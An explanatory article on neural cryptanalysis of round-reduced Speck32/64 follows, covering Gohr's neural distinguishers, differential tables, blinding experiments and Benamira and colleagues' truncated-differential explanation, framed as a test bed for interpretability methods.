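# What neural networks learn from weakened ciphers, and whether they can test interpretability methods

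## Ciphers, differences and distinguishers

Neural cryptanalysis uses neural networks to find statistical weaknesses in ciphers. Its present form dates from 2019, when Aron Gohr, a cryptographer at the German information-security office BSI, trained a network on the output of a shortened version of Speck, a cipher from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis* (2019), Gohr reported that the network distinguished this output from random data somewhat more often than the standard expert tool did. One of the open questions he listed was how much knowledge anyone could extract from such a result.

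Cryptographers have since proposed several answers. These matter outside cryptography too, because explanations of what a neural network has learned are usually hard to check. With a million photographs, for example, nobody knows for certain what there was to learn. A cipher is a short piece of exact, public code that can produce as much data as needed, and for the smallest ciphers a computer can calculate some of the relevant probabilities exactly.

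### Block ciphers and rounds

A block cipher is a function that scrambles a fixed-size block of bits using a secret key. Anyone with the key can reverse the scrambling, so two different blocks scrambled with the same key never produce the same output. Designers generally build a block cipher by repeating one simple keyed step, called a round, many times. As Gerault explained in *Can AI Beat Cryptographers*, they want a cipher that someone without the key cannot tell from a random permutation, meaning a random one-to-one reshuffling of all possible blocks.

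Speck32/64 is the smallest member of the Speck family. It encrypts blocks of 32 bits under a key of 64 bits, in 22 rounds. Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues (2013), in *The Simon and Speck Families of Lightweight Block Ciphers*, designed the family for devices with very little computing power, and they preferred a simple round repeated often to a complicated one repeated less. The cipher splits the block into a left half l and a right half r, of 16 bits each. A round turns these into new halves l′ and r′ with the help of a 16-bit round key k:

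l′ = ((l ⋙ 7) + r mod 2¹⁶) ⊕ k

r′ = (r ⋘ 2) ⊕ l′

The sign ⋙ 7 means a rotation seven places to the right, in which bits that drop off one end come back in at the other, and ⋘ 2 means a rotation two places to the left. The sign ⊕ means XOR, which compares two words bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 elsewhere. The plus sign means addition mod 2¹⁶, which is ordinary binary addition that discards anything beyond the sixteenth bit. The cipher consists only of these operations and a key schedule, which expands the 64-bit key into 22 round keys by reusing the round function.

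Most of the security comes from addition. Rotation and XOR are linear, meaning every output bit is an XOR of certain input bits, so a cipher that used only these operations would reduce to an easily solved system of linear equations. Addition is nonlinear because of its carries. A carry passes to the next position whenever at least two of three bits (the two input bits and the incoming carry) are 1, so a bit of the sum can depend on every bit to its right.

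A round-reduced cipher is a cipher run for fewer rounds than its designers specify. Cryptanalysts study these because the full cipher usually resists them, and the number of rounds they can break indicates how much safety margin is left. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of Round-Reduced Simon and Speck*, Abed, List and colleagues attacked slightly more than half the rounds of several versions and described the work as "only of academic interest". Beaulieu and colleagues, who designed Simon and Speck, deliberately chose a tighter margin than is traditional and hoped that their simple rounds would "invite analysis", which they did. Even so, the key-recovery attacks on Speck32/64 that Bao, Lu and colleagues collected in *More Insight on Deep Learning-aided Cryptanalysis* in 2023 reach at most 15 of the 22 rounds, and Gohr's networks work on 5 to 8.

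### Differences and the travelling carry

In differential cryptanalysis, which Biham and Shamir introduced in 1991, an analyst picks two plaintext blocks with a chosen difference, encrypts both under the same key, and looks at the difference between the two ciphertexts. The difference between two values is their XOR.

Working with pairs is useful because the key largely cancels out. XORing both members of a pair with the same round key k leaves their difference unchanged, since (x ⊕ k) ⊕ (x′ ⊕ k) = x ⊕ x′. Rotating both members only rotates their difference. In Speck, a difference therefore passes through a round predictably until it reaches the addition, which can turn it into any of several differences.

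The differential probability measures how often each of them happens. For a function f on b-bit inputs, an input difference Δx and an output difference Δy, it is the share of inputs for which the one leads to the other:

P(Δx → Δy) = #{x : f(x) ⊕ f(x ⊕ Δx) = Δy} / 2ᵇ

A difference table (cryptographers write DDT, for difference distribution table) lists this probability for every combination of input and output difference.

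Gohr's main experiments on Speck use one input difference, 0x0040 in the left half and 0x0000 in the right. The prefix 0x marks hexadecimal notation, in which each digit stands for four bits, so 0x0040 is a word with a single 1, at position 6 counting from 0 on the right. The rotation by seven moves that 1 to position 15, the top bit of the word. Flipping the top bit of one input to the addition flips only the top bit of the sum, because any carry out of that position is discarded. After one round, the difference is therefore always 0x8000 in both halves.

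In the second round the rotation brings the left half's 1 down to position 8, and the addition receives the input differences 0x0100 and 0x8000. In 2021 Benamira, Gerault and colleagues, in *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis*, set out what can leave it:

| Output difference | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0x8100 | 1/2 |
| 0x8300 | 1/4 |
| 0x8700 | 1/8 |
| 0x8f00 | 1/16 |
| 0x9f00 | 1/32 |
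| 0xbf00 | 1/64 |
| 0xff00 | 1/128 |
| 0x7f00 | 1/128 |

Flipping bit 8 of one input raises or lowers the sum by 256. When the sum rises, if its bit 8 was 0, that bit becomes 1 and the change ends there. If it was 1, it becomes 0 and a carry passes to bit 9, where the same two cases apply. For random inputs the two cases are equally likely, so each extra step of the carry halves the probability. Lowering the sum works the same way, with borrows instead of carries. The other input difference, 0x8000, always flips the top bit. In the last row of the table, the carry reaches the top bit and flips it back.

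*Efficient Algorithms for Computing Differential Properties of Addition* (Lipmaa and Moriai, 2001) gives a rule for calculating these probabilities by hand, without running the addition. The probability is 2⁻ʷ, where w is the number of positions, excluding the top one, at which the bits of the two input differences and the output difference are not all equal. For 0x8100 only position 8 counts, which gives 1/2; for 0x8300 positions 8 and 9 count, which gives 1/4.

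The first step is to rule out combinations of differences that cannot occur. The three lowest bits must XOR to 0, and wherever the three bits at one position agree, the three bits at the next higher position must XOR to their shared value. By Lipmaa and Moriai's formula, ½ · (7/8)¹⁵, only about 7 in 100 combinations of 16-bit differences can occur.

After two rounds of Speck with this input difference, the left half's difference is one of the eight values in the table, and the second update formula determines the right half's difference from it. So only eight of the roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit differences ever appear.

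From the third round on, each of the eight differences branches again, usually at several bits at once, and different branches start to reach the same difference. Benamira and colleagues searched for the most likely single route through five rounds and found one that ends in 0x802a/d4a8 and has probability 2⁻¹³, or about 1 in 8,000. By chance, a given 32-bit difference would appear about once in 4.3 billion pairs, so this route alone makes 0x802a/d4a8 about half a million times more common than chance would.

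A complete difference table for Speck32/64 would need 2⁶⁴ entries. Gohr computed only the row for the input difference 0x0040/0000, at each number of rounds up to eight. According to the notes in his code repository, *deep speck*, this takes about 300 days of processor time and 70 gigabytes of memory, and produces a file of about 35 gigabytes for every round.

This row is a prediction, not a count of actual encryptions. Gohr calculated it round by round under the Markov assumption, which treats each round as having a fresh random key, so the probability of the next difference depends only on the current one. The assumption is standard and usually good, but it means that the table, like any table of differences, does not describe the values of the ciphertexts themselves.

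### The distinguishing game

A distinguisher is a procedure that tells cipher output from random data better than chance. If the procedure is a trained neural network, it is usually called a neural distinguisher. Cryptanalysts care about distinguishers partly because they can use them to build attacks that recover keys, as Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues note in *SoK*, a survey of five years of this work.

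In Gohr's game, the player gets one pair of ciphertexts at a time, without the key, and must say whether it is "real" or "random". Each kind comes up half of the time. For a real pair, a computer draws a random key and a random plaintext, makes a second plaintext that differs from the first by 0x0040/0000, and encrypts both for the chosen number of rounds. For a random pair, it encrypts two unrelated random plaintexts, which amounts to giving the player 64 random bits.

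Three numbers measure how well the player does. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. The true positive rate is the share of real pairs that the player labels real, and the true negative rate is the share of random pairs that the player labels random. Because real and random pairs are equally frequent, accuracy is the average of these two rates, and guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Reading the rates separately is useful because a player who answers "real" to everything has a perfect true positive rate but an accuracy of only 0.5.

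A player can use a difference table to decide whether a ciphertext pair is real or random. The player XORs the two ciphertexts and looks up the probability of the resulting difference in the table. Two different plaintexts never encrypt to the same ciphertext, so there are 2³² − 1 possible differences, all equally likely in the random case. The player therefore answers "real" if the probability in the table exceeds 1/(2³² − 1), and "random" otherwise.

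After two rounds this player would be almost infallible, because real pairs show one of eight differences and random pairs practically never do. Further rounds spread the probability out, and the advantage shrinks. Benamira and colleagues reprint Gohr's figures for the table:

| Rounds | Accuracy | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.911 | 0.877 | 0.947 |
| 6 | 0.758 | 0.680 | 0.837 |
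| 7 | 0.591 | 0.543 | 0.640 |
| 8 | 0.512 | 0.496 | 0.527 |

Gohr's neural distinguishers beat every accuracy in this list, by 0.2 to 3 percentage points. The list's eight-round accuracy of 0.512 is a weak signal but a real one, because random guessing on a million test pairs would score within about 0.001 of one half 95% of the time. That accuracy is also for a single pair at a time, and someone with many pairs from the same source can combine the evidence.

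The table's accuracy depends heavily on how it is filled. Gerault tried filling one by counting differences in ten million sample pairs, and it reached an accuracy of only 0.73 at five rounds. Ten million pairs leave nearly all of the 4.3 billion cells empty. An empty cell doesn't show whether its difference is rare or just hasn't come up yet, a problem the calculated table doesn't have.

For a player who has nothing but the difference to go on, the look-up rule is also the best possible one. The reasoning is short. For any difference δ, let p(δ) be its probability among real pairs and u(δ) its probability among random pairs. Whatever the player answers on seeing δ, the answer is right for one of the two kinds and wrong for the other, so the player does best by naming the likelier kind. Adding up over all differences gives the highest accuracy anyone can reach:

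best accuracy = ½ + ¼ · Σ |p(δ) − u(δ)|

Half of that sum is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Solving the formula for this distance gives about 0.82 for the table's accuracy at five rounds and about 0.02 for its accuracy at eight. *An Assessment of Differential-Neural Distinguishers* (Neumann, Gohr and Leander, 2022) examines the same kind of link between a trained network's accuracy and a standard measure of how far apart the two distributions are.

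If the probabilities in the table are right, any network that scores higher than the table must be using information about the two ciphertexts that their XOR difference does not contain.

### Why the code is not enough

Speck may still have undiscovered statistical regularities, even though it consists of only two lines of formulas and a key schedule, and anyone can run it. The formulas specify how to encrypt one block under one key. Finding a regularity requires working out how the cipher behaves across an enormous number of blocks and keys.

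Sometimes a difference table has to be computed by brute force, and there is not enough computing power to finish it. One row took 300 processor-days. The table has about 4.3 billion rows, so at that rate the whole table would take some 3.5 billion processor-years, even though the cipher's block is so small that few people would use it. With a 128-bit block, a single row would have 2¹²⁸ entries. Lipmaa and Moriai observed more generally that the structure of modern ciphers makes exact evaluation of their differential properties infeasible, so people often fall back on heuristics. They solved the problem exactly for one addition, but that solution does not cover twenty-two additions with rotations in between.

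A deeper problem is deciding what to tabulate. A pair of 32-bit ciphertexts has 64 bits, and a regularity may sit in any combination of them. The difference table reduces the 64 bits to 32 and discards the rest of the information. This choice is sensible and has worked for three decades, but others are possible. For instance, the second update formula gives r = (l′ ⊕ r′) ⋙ 2, so anyone who holds a ciphertext can compute the right half as it stood before the last round, without any key. This follows directly from the code published in 2013, but the code alone does not settle whether or how it helps to tell real pairs from random ones.

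### What an interpretability method tries to recover

Interpretability is the effort to understand what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A network that plays the distinguishing game has many fitted weights, around 100,000 in Gohr's case by Benamira and colleagues' estimate, and outputs a single score between 0 and 1. Its accuracy measures how well it plays. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes this behavioural knowledge from mechanistic knowledge, which concerns how the network computes its output.

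Techniques differ in how close they get to that goal. An attribution method scores how much each part of the input mattered to a given output, so for a cipher network it ranks the ciphertext bits. Barez and colleagues point out that such scores may not reveal what the network does with the bits, that different attribution methods can disagree widely about the same prediction, and that some methods' scores barely change when the network's weights do. In probing, researchers train a simple second classifier to predict some quantity, such as a difference one round earlier, from the network's internal activity. Even when the classifier succeeds, the network may not be using that quantity. Circuit analysis is the most ambitious technique, because it tries to identify the internal steps themselves. Researchers test its claims by altering those steps and observing the output.

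Testing whether any of these techniques gives correct results requires a case where the correct result, called the ground truth, is already known. With ciphers, "ground truth" can mean three different things, which are easy to confuse.

A *known process* means that the researcher knows exactly how the data arose, which is true for every cipher network. The researcher has the code, can generate unlimited fresh pairs, and can keep the keys, so they can decrypt a pair by a round or two and inspect the states in between. To check a claim that real pairs tend to show a certain pattern two rounds before the end, they can count how often the pattern appears.

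A *known optimum* means that the researcher knows the best result any classifier could achieve. For classifiers that see only differences, the difference table gives this optimum, as far as the Markov assumption holds. Less is known about whole ciphertext pairs. Bao and colleagues worked out what information an optimal distinguisher could use if it ignores the key schedule. The last round key enters both halves of both ciphertexts, so each half on its own looks random, but the key cancels when two halves are XORed together. The four halves give three independent combinations, or 48 bits. This identifies the usable information exactly, but doesn't give the best accuracy achievable with it. A table over 48 bits would have about 280 trillion cells.

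A *known mechanism* means that the researcher knows what the network computes internally. A researcher can know the process and the optimum without knowing the mechanism. For example, two programs could both play the game on differences at five rounds optimally. One could store Gohr's 35-gigabyte file and look up the answer, while the other could store nothing and recalculate the probability from Lipmaa and Moriai's rule every time, however long that takes. They would give the same answer for every pair, but a correct account of how one works would be false of the other.

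Some networks have a known mechanism because people built them that way. *Tracr* (2023) is a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. *InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of transformers that implement known circuits but have weights close to those of ordinarily trained ones. Its premise is that nobody knows the true circuits of the models people care about, so nobody can validate a method on them. A network trained on Speck is like those models in this respect, because its internal workings are whatever training produced, even though its data come from a completely specified source.

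## Gohr's network for Speck

Before 2019, researchers had little reason to expect neural networks to do well against modern ciphers, whose designers try to leave nothing in the output to learn. Gohr quoted the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who in 2015 thought neural networks unsuited to "the high-entropy, seemingly random world of cryptography". The successes up to then were against easier targets: historical ciphers such as Vigenère and Enigma (with most of Enigma's settings fixed), and an encryption scheme built from neural networks.

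Gohr's paper, *Improving Attacks on Round-Reduced Speck32/64 Using Deep Learning*, appeared at the CRYPTO conference in 2019. In their survey, Gerault and colleagues say it differed from earlier work because it dealt with a modern cipher and beat the best conventional results. They counted 178 works citing it by May 2024.

### The task and the training data

Gohr trained a separate network for each number of rounds from five to eight. The training set held ten million ciphertext pairs from the distinguishing game, each labeled with the right answer. An ordinary computer produces a few million such pairs in seconds. The network's input was the 64 bits of the two ciphertexts, without the key or the plaintexts.

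The real pairs all came from plaintexts with the difference 0x0040/0000, which Gohr picked because after one round it always turns into a difference with very few 1s. This is an odd choice by the usual standards of differential cryptanalysis, because Benamira and colleagues found that another input difference, 0x2800/0010, has a five-round route with probability 2⁻⁹, sixteen times as likely as the best route from Gohr's. But a network they trained on that difference reached only 75.85% accuracy at five rounds, compared with 92.9% for Gohr's. They think this is because no input difference has a likelier route than Gohr's through three or four rounds, so the differences still follow a strong pattern one or two rounds before the end.

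Gohr also wrote a program that looks for good input differences without relying on this kind of expertise. According to the notes to *deep speck*, the program trains a small network on three rounds of Speck with a randomly chosen difference, then reuses that network to evaluate other differences from only a few examples each. Gohr pointed out that this requires access to the network's internals because its final scores are not enough.

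### The network, block by block

The network is a residual network, in which each block adds its input to its output so that later blocks can still use that input. It first arranges the 64 input bits in a grid of four rows and sixteen columns. The rows are the left and right halves of the first ciphertext, C_l and C_r, followed by those of the second, C′_l and C′_r. Each column holds the four bits at the same position in the four halves.

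The first block works on one column at a time. It computes 32 different weighted sums of the column's four bits, using the same weights in all sixteen columns. A normalisation step then rescales the results to a common range, and a function called ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The ReLU step matters because no weighted sum of two bits equals their XOR, however one chooses the weights. Two sums with a ReLU after each are enough:

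a ⊕ b = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

So the first block can compute the difference between the two ciphertexts, or the XOR of any other two rows, but training may not lead it to do so.

The output is a grid of 32 rows and 16 columns, which passes through one to ten residual blocks. Each block has two layers, and each layer computes 32 new weighted sums for every column from that column and its immediate neighbours. Information can therefore move one column per layer, so a column's values can depend on five columns of the input after one block and on all 16 after ten. Carries in an addition also move from one position to the next, so the design seems a reasonable fit for Speck's additions. It fits the rotations less well, because they move bits by up to seven places at once.

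The last block computes 64 numbers from all 512 in the grid, another 64 from those, and then a single number, which the sigmoid function maps into the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counts as "real". Many scores are not far from 0.5. Bao and colleagues print eight example pairs with scores between 0.35 and 0.77, and the network classifies five of them correctly.

Of the network's roughly 100,000 parameters, 61,440 are weights in the ten residual blocks and another 32,768 are in the first layer of the last block. A version with only one residual block has about 43,000 parameters. All the trained networks that Gohr published in *deep speck* are this smaller version, and he notes that they do slightly worse than the paper's figures at five and six rounds.

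Even the larger network takes up only about 0.4 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, while the difference table for each number of rounds takes up 35 gigabytes. But the table is much faster. Bao and colleagues timed both on about a million pairs, and the network took roughly twelve seconds while the table took a thirtieth of a second. Benamira and colleagues count 137,280 multiplications per pair for the network, which matches the version with one residual block. *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (2026) proposes a way to avoid many of the 32-bit multiplications.

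Training starts from random weights. The computer runs a batch of pairs through the network, compares the scores with the labels, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For five to seven rounds, a few minutes of this on one consumer graphics card were enough to beat the difference table. Gohr improved the seven-round network further with a scheme that needs more computation, in which the six-round network helps to produce better training data.

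With the basic training method, the network learned nothing useful at eight rounds. Gohr succeeded by starting from the trained seven-round network and adapting it to eight rounds in stages. Bao and colleagues later reached the same accuracy with less computation. They kept the first block and the residual blocks of a seven-round network fixed, and trained only the last block on eight-round data. This suggests that what the fixed layers extract from a ciphertext pair at seven rounds is also useful at eight.

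The architecture is not a general-purpose code breaker. Gohr warned that simple machine-learning approaches struggle even to tell whether a 64-bit number contains an odd number of 1s, which is the XOR of all its bits. He considered the choice of task and the structure of the network crucial to the result.

### Accuracy against the difference table

Gohr compared his networks with the full difference table. Benamira and colleagues reprint the results:

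| Rounds | Table: accuracy | Network: accuracy | Network: true positive rate | Network: true negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% | 90.4% | 95.4% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% | 72.4% | 85.3% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% | 53.3% | 69.9% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% | 51.9% | 50.8% |

The network's gains over the table are small in percentage points, but the table was already a very strong baseline. At five rounds, the table misclassifies 8.9% of pairs and the network 7.1%, which is a fifth fewer errors. At seven rounds, the table's accuracy is 9.1 percentage points above guessing and the network's is 11.6 points above, a margin more than a quarter larger.

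The eight-round result is less certain. The network beat the table by 0.2 percentage points, and the uncertainty on the network's accuracy is 0.1. Bao and colleagues later reported 51.35% for the network and 51.16% for the table, which is nearly the same gap, so the improvement is probably real but very small. Gohr's networks did not go beyond eight rounds, and later attempts at more rounds produced disputed gains.

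The seven-round network is more accurate than the table only because it is better at rejecting random pairs. It correctly rejects 69.9% of them, compared with 64.0% for the table. It correctly labels slightly fewer of the real pairs, 53.3% compared with 54.3%.

Benamira and colleagues call the comparison unfair because the network receives both ciphertexts in full, while the table can use only their XOR. Another possible reason for the gap is that the table's probabilities are slightly off for the actual cipher, since they rest on the Markov assumption of independent round keys. A network that used only differences could then beat the table by learning how often each difference actually occurs.

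### The real-differences experiment

To test whether the networks use anything besides differences, Gohr ran an experiment that does not involve the table. He took only real pairs and altered some of them. For each altered pair, he drew a random 32-bit blinding value M and XORed it into both ciphertexts, turning (C, C′) into (C ⊕ M, C′ ⊕ M).

This leaves the difference unchanged, because M cancels just as a round key does. For example, the four-bit values 0110 and 0011 have the difference 0101. XORing 1010 into both changes them to 1100 and 1001, but their difference is still 0101.

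Gohr then tested whether the networks he had already trained could tell blinded pairs from unblinded ones without further training. A score of 0.5 or more counted as "unblinded".

A procedure that uses only differences must fail this test. Suppose it labels a share q of the unblinded pairs "real". The blinded pairs have the same differences in the same proportions, so it labels the same share q of them "real" too, and all of those answers are wrong. With equal numbers of both kinds, its accuracy is

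½ · q + ½ · (1 − q) = ½

whatever q is. This holds even if the procedure has a perfect knowledge of how often each difference occurs. Errors in the difference table make no difference either, because the argument never uses the table.

The networks did better than one half at every number of rounds, with an accuracy of 70.7% at five rounds, 60.6% at six, 55.1% at seven and 50.7% at eight, each with an uncertainty of about 0.1 percentage points. So they must use something about the ciphertexts besides the difference between them, even at eight rounds, where the gain over the table is hard to see.

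The experiment also shows that Speck produces some ciphertext pairs more often than others with the same difference. About 4.3 billion ciphertext pairs (C, C ⊕ δ) share any given difference δ, and the difference table assigns them all the same probability. Blinding replaces a real pair with one chosen uniformly at random from this group. The networks detect the replacement, which would be impossible if real pairs were already spread evenly over the group, because blinding would then have no statistical effect.

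Together with the earlier table, these figures give an idea of how much the networks depend on the extra information. At five rounds, the network labels 90.4% of ordinary real pairs and 4.6% of random pairs "real". Its 70.7% accuracy in the blinding test implies that it also labels about 49% of the blinded pairs "real", which keep their difference but lose everything else.

In the original game, the difference alone is enough to classify most pairs correctly, so the network gains only 1.8 percentage points over the table by using further information. In the blinding test, the difference is useless, so the network has to rely on the further information. The 70.7% is a minimum, because Gohr had trained the network for another task. A network trained specifically to spot blinding might do better.

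### Networks that received only differences

Benamira and colleagues approached the same problem from the other side. They trained new networks on the difference C ⊕ C′ alone, again with ten million pairs, so that the networks and the table had the same information. The advantage disappeared:

| Rounds | Difference table | Network, differences only | Network, both ciphertexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 90.6% | 92.9% |
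| 6 | 75.8% | 75.4% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 58.3% | 61.6% |

The difference-only networks are slightly less accurate than the table. This counts against the idea that Gohr's networks beat the table by learning more accurate frequencies for the differences, since networks that could learn nothing else did not beat it. The seven-round comparison is less reliable than the other two because Gohr's 61.6% came from his more computationally intensive training scheme, which may explain part of the gap.

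The network comes close to the table's accuracy, reaching 90.6% at five rounds, even though its ten million training pairs can contain at most about 0.2% of the possible differences. This suggests that it learned regularities that also apply to differences absent from its training data.

### Blinding with a repeated word

The real-differences experiment shows that there is extra information but gives little idea of where it is. Gohr narrowed this down with a second kind of blinding. He drew a random 16-bit word a and used it for both halves of the blinding value, so that every one of the four words in a pair changed in the same way:

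(C_l, C_r, C′_l, C′_r) → (C_l ⊕ a, C_r ⊕ a, C′_l ⊕ a, C′_r ⊕ a)

This time the networks could not tell blinded pairs from unblinded ones.

Both blindings preserve the difference between the ciphertexts. Blinding with a repeated word also preserves C_l ⊕ C_r, the XOR of the two halves of a single ciphertext, because the repeated word cancels. An ordinary 32-bit blinding value has two unrelated halves, which turn C_l ⊕ C_r into random bits. The networks can detect the ordinary blinding but not the repeated-word one, so the extra information must involve how the two halves of a ciphertext relate to each other.

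The result also rules out an explanation based on the key schedule. Speck computes all its round keys from the same 64-bit key, so they are not independent, and a network might have found some trace of this. In the last round, Speck XORs the round key k into the left half, then XORs the left half into the right half. XORing a into all four words therefore has the same effect as replacing k with k ⊕ a. The blinded pair is what Speck would have produced with a random last round key independent of the earlier ones.

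For five rounds, this is a complete test of the key schedule. The first four round keys contain 64 bits in total and can take any combination of values, so they are independent of each other. Only the fifth depends on the others, and the blinding removes that dependence, which should have affected a network that relied on it. For six or more rounds, the test is weaker because the blinding changes only the last round key and leaves any dependence among the earlier ones. Gohr also used his networks in a key-recovery attack on 11 of Speck's 22 rounds. He reported that the attack was about 200 times faster than the previous record and about equally effective when all the round keys were independent.

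Gohr's networks were not trained to spot a repeated word. Bao and colleagues tried such training at six rounds, but the network they trained to tell blinded pairs from unblinded ones failed. They also trained one network to separate ordinary real pairs from random data and another to separate blinded real pairs from random data. The accuracies were 79.06% and 79.11%, so the blinding had removed nothing useful. This agrees with their analysis of the cipher, in which the last round key already hides everything a second unknown word could hide.

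These experiments leave many possibilities open. The XOR of the two halves has sixteen bits for each ciphertext, and perhaps only a few of them matter, or they matter only in combination with certain differences. In 2019, nobody could say what the extra information was, or why real pairs with the same difference should favour some ciphertext values over others. Benamira and colleagues then looked for an answer in the differences one and two rounds earlier, and Bao and colleagues looked at the known values that enter the last addition.

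## The first explanation of the Speck network: differences in earlier rounds

Benamira and colleagues presented their explanation at the EUROCRYPT conference in 2021. They wanted to know what kind of cryptanalysis Gohr's network had learned, and whether cryptographers already knew it. They began with cryptanalysis, looking for a property shared by the network's most confident answers and then building a distinguisher by hand to exploit it. They also took a machine-learning approach, replacing the parts of the network one by one with parts that are easier to read. They wrote that this approach "allows a full interpretability of the distinguisher".

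### What the confident pairs have in common

They ran 100,000 real five-round pairs through the network and kept those that scored above 0.9. These pairs might simply have very common ciphertext differences. To test this, they took each difference found among the high-scoring pairs, made 10,000 pairs of random values with that difference, and counted how many the network classified as real.

For most of the differences, the network accepted about 75% of the pairs. A procedure that used only the difference would have given all 10,000 pairs with the same difference the same score, so it would have accepted all or none of them. The network also did not always accept more pairs when the difference was more common. It accepted only 38% of the new pairs with the difference 0x8626/caa4, which occurred 40 times among the confident pairs, but 75% of those with 0x8e1a/da98, which occurred 39 times.

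Benamira and colleagues had kept the key for every pair, so they could then decrypt the confident pairs by one or two rounds and record the differences there. For each of the 1,000 most common of these earlier differences, they again made 10,000 random pairs with that difference and encrypted them through the remaining rounds under random keys. The network accepted 99% or 100% of the pairs for almost every difference. The difference one or two rounds before the end is therefore a much better predictor of the network's output than the difference at the end.

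Some bits of the earlier differences hardly varied. Among the 1,000 most common differences of the confident pairs, the leading bit of each half was 1 about 98% of the time. Among those of real pairs that scored below 0.1, it was 1 only about half of the time. From the steadiest bits, the researchers put together two truncated differentials, which are patterns that fix some bits of a difference and leave the others free. An asterisk marks a free bit:

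| After round | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | `10*****00*****00` | `10*****00*****10` |
| 4 | `10*****10*****10` | `10*****10*****00` |

Each pattern fixes 12 of the 32 bits, so a random difference fits it about once in 4,096 times. (The full list of biases in the paper, labelled as two rounds back, fits the round-4 pattern better than the round-3 one, so it may describe round 4.)

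In a new sample, 87.7% of real pairs followed the round-3 pattern, and the network accepted 99.3% of those. These accepted pairs made up 87.1% of all real pairs. The network accepted 90.4% of real pairs in total, so about 96% of the real pairs it accepted followed the pattern. It accepted only about a quarter of the real pairs that didn't. Only half of the real pairs followed the round-4 pattern, but the network accepted practically all of those, an even higher rate than for the round-3 pattern.

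### Where the pattern comes from

The pattern results from how carries travel in Speck's additions. After two rounds, the most likely difference is 0x8100 in the left half and 0x8102 in the right. In the third round, the rotation moves the left half's two 1s to positions 8 and 1. The right half has 1s at positions 15, 8 and 1. So both inputs to the addition differ at positions 8 and 1, and only one of them differs at position 15.

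Where both inputs differ, the two changes cancel in that bit of the sum, but half of the time they change the carry into the next position. Each further step to the left halves the probability again. A change that starts at position 1 often affects position 2 or 3 but reaches position 7 only about once in 64 times. Likewise, a change that starts at position 8 rarely reaches position 14. Positions 2 to 6 and 9 to 13 are the free bits of the left half in the round-3 pattern. The 1 at position 15 usually remains because nothing cancels it.

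With each further round, the rotations move the unreliable bits to new places, where they start new carries. Benamira and colleagues estimate that these bits take three to four rounds to spread through the whole block.

### How much of the network's behaviour the pattern covers

To check that a network could detect the pattern, the researchers retrained Gohr's design on a new task. Half of the pairs had differences that followed the round-3 pattern. The researchers encrypted all the pairs for two more rounds, and the network had to tell the two kinds apart from the ciphertexts alone. It reached an accuracy of 96.6%, correctly identifying 99.95% of the pairs with the pattern and 93.2% of those without it.

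This result shows that such a network can detect traces of the pattern after two rounds of encryption, even without the keys. It doesn't show that Gohr's network, trained for a different task, uses these traces. The acceptance counts are stronger evidence because they come from Gohr's network itself, but they are only correlations. Real pairs that break the pattern at round 3 probably also tend to have rarer differences at round 5, so the ordinary difference table may reject many of the same pairs. Benamira and colleagues do not give the table's acceptance rates for comparison.

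The pattern also cannot fully explain the network's accuracy at six rounds. Suppose a player could see whether each pair followed the pattern two rounds before the end, and answered "real" whenever it did. At five rounds, this player would be right about 94% of the time, slightly more often than the network. At six rounds, only 49.9% of real pairs follow the corresponding pattern, so the player would be right 75% of the time. The network reaches 78.8%, so it must be using something more, perhaps partial matches or other bits. Almost a third of the real pairs it accepts at six rounds do not follow the pattern.

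The researchers suggested that the network might be learning a form of differential-linear cryptanalysis, a technique Langford and Hellman introduced in 1994. It follows a difference through the first rounds and then uses linear masks, which select bits whose XOR is biased towards 0 or 1. A network could combine many such biases and account for how they depend on each other. The survey by Gerault and colleagues treats this as a proposal. Bao and colleagues object that purely differential-linear properties follow from the difference table, so they cannot explain why the network does better than the table. The idea has lasted longer as an explanation of networks that receive only differences. *On the Mismatch between Neural-Discovered Differential-Linear Features and Long-Round Distinguisher Construction* (Peyrin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work in which the features of such networks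 are interpreted as classical linear masks.

According to Gerault and colleagues, later researchers used the same observation about truncated differentials to search automatically for input differences that suit neural distinguishers.

### A distinguisher without a network

If the useful information lies in earlier differences, a conventional procedure should be able to use it too, but nobody can decrypt the last round without its key. Benamira and colleagues' distinguisher therefore tries every value of the relevant last-round key bits. For each value, it computes the difference the pair would have had one round earlier and looks up how common that difference is among real pairs. It then averages these frequencies. Most of the guessed key values are wrong, but the average still tends to be higher for real pairs than for random ones.

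This procedure uses more information than the ciphertext difference. The result of undoing an addition depends on the actual values, so two pairs with the same ciphertext difference can have different averages.

For a fair comparison with the network, the researchers filled their table from only ten million pairs. With that many pairs, Gerault's table of complete differences reached only 73% accuracy at five rounds. The first improvement he described in his talk was to count only the XOR of the two halves' differences, which has 16 bits. Accuracy rose to 85%, even though the table contained less information. By Speck's second formula, these 16 bits are the right half's difference one round earlier, apart from a rotation.

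The final version uses a bit-selection mask, which specifies the input bits to keep, in this case 13 in each half. The truncated differentials alone would have suggested keeping 6 in each half, and the researchers added the others to improve the accuracy. The truncated differentials therefore inspired the design, but the distinguisher's success does not show that the information comes specifically from those 12 bits or from round 3.

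| Rounds | Difference table | Averaging distinguisher | Gohr's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.98% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.79% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 60.28% | 61.6% |

The averaging distinguisher matches the network at five and six rounds, but at seven it closes only about half the gap between the table and the network. Much of the rest probably comes from the sampled table. When Bao and colleagues tested averaging with the complete difference table for one round fewer, it scored 93.64%, 79.46% and 62.40% at five, six and seven rounds, beating the network each time.

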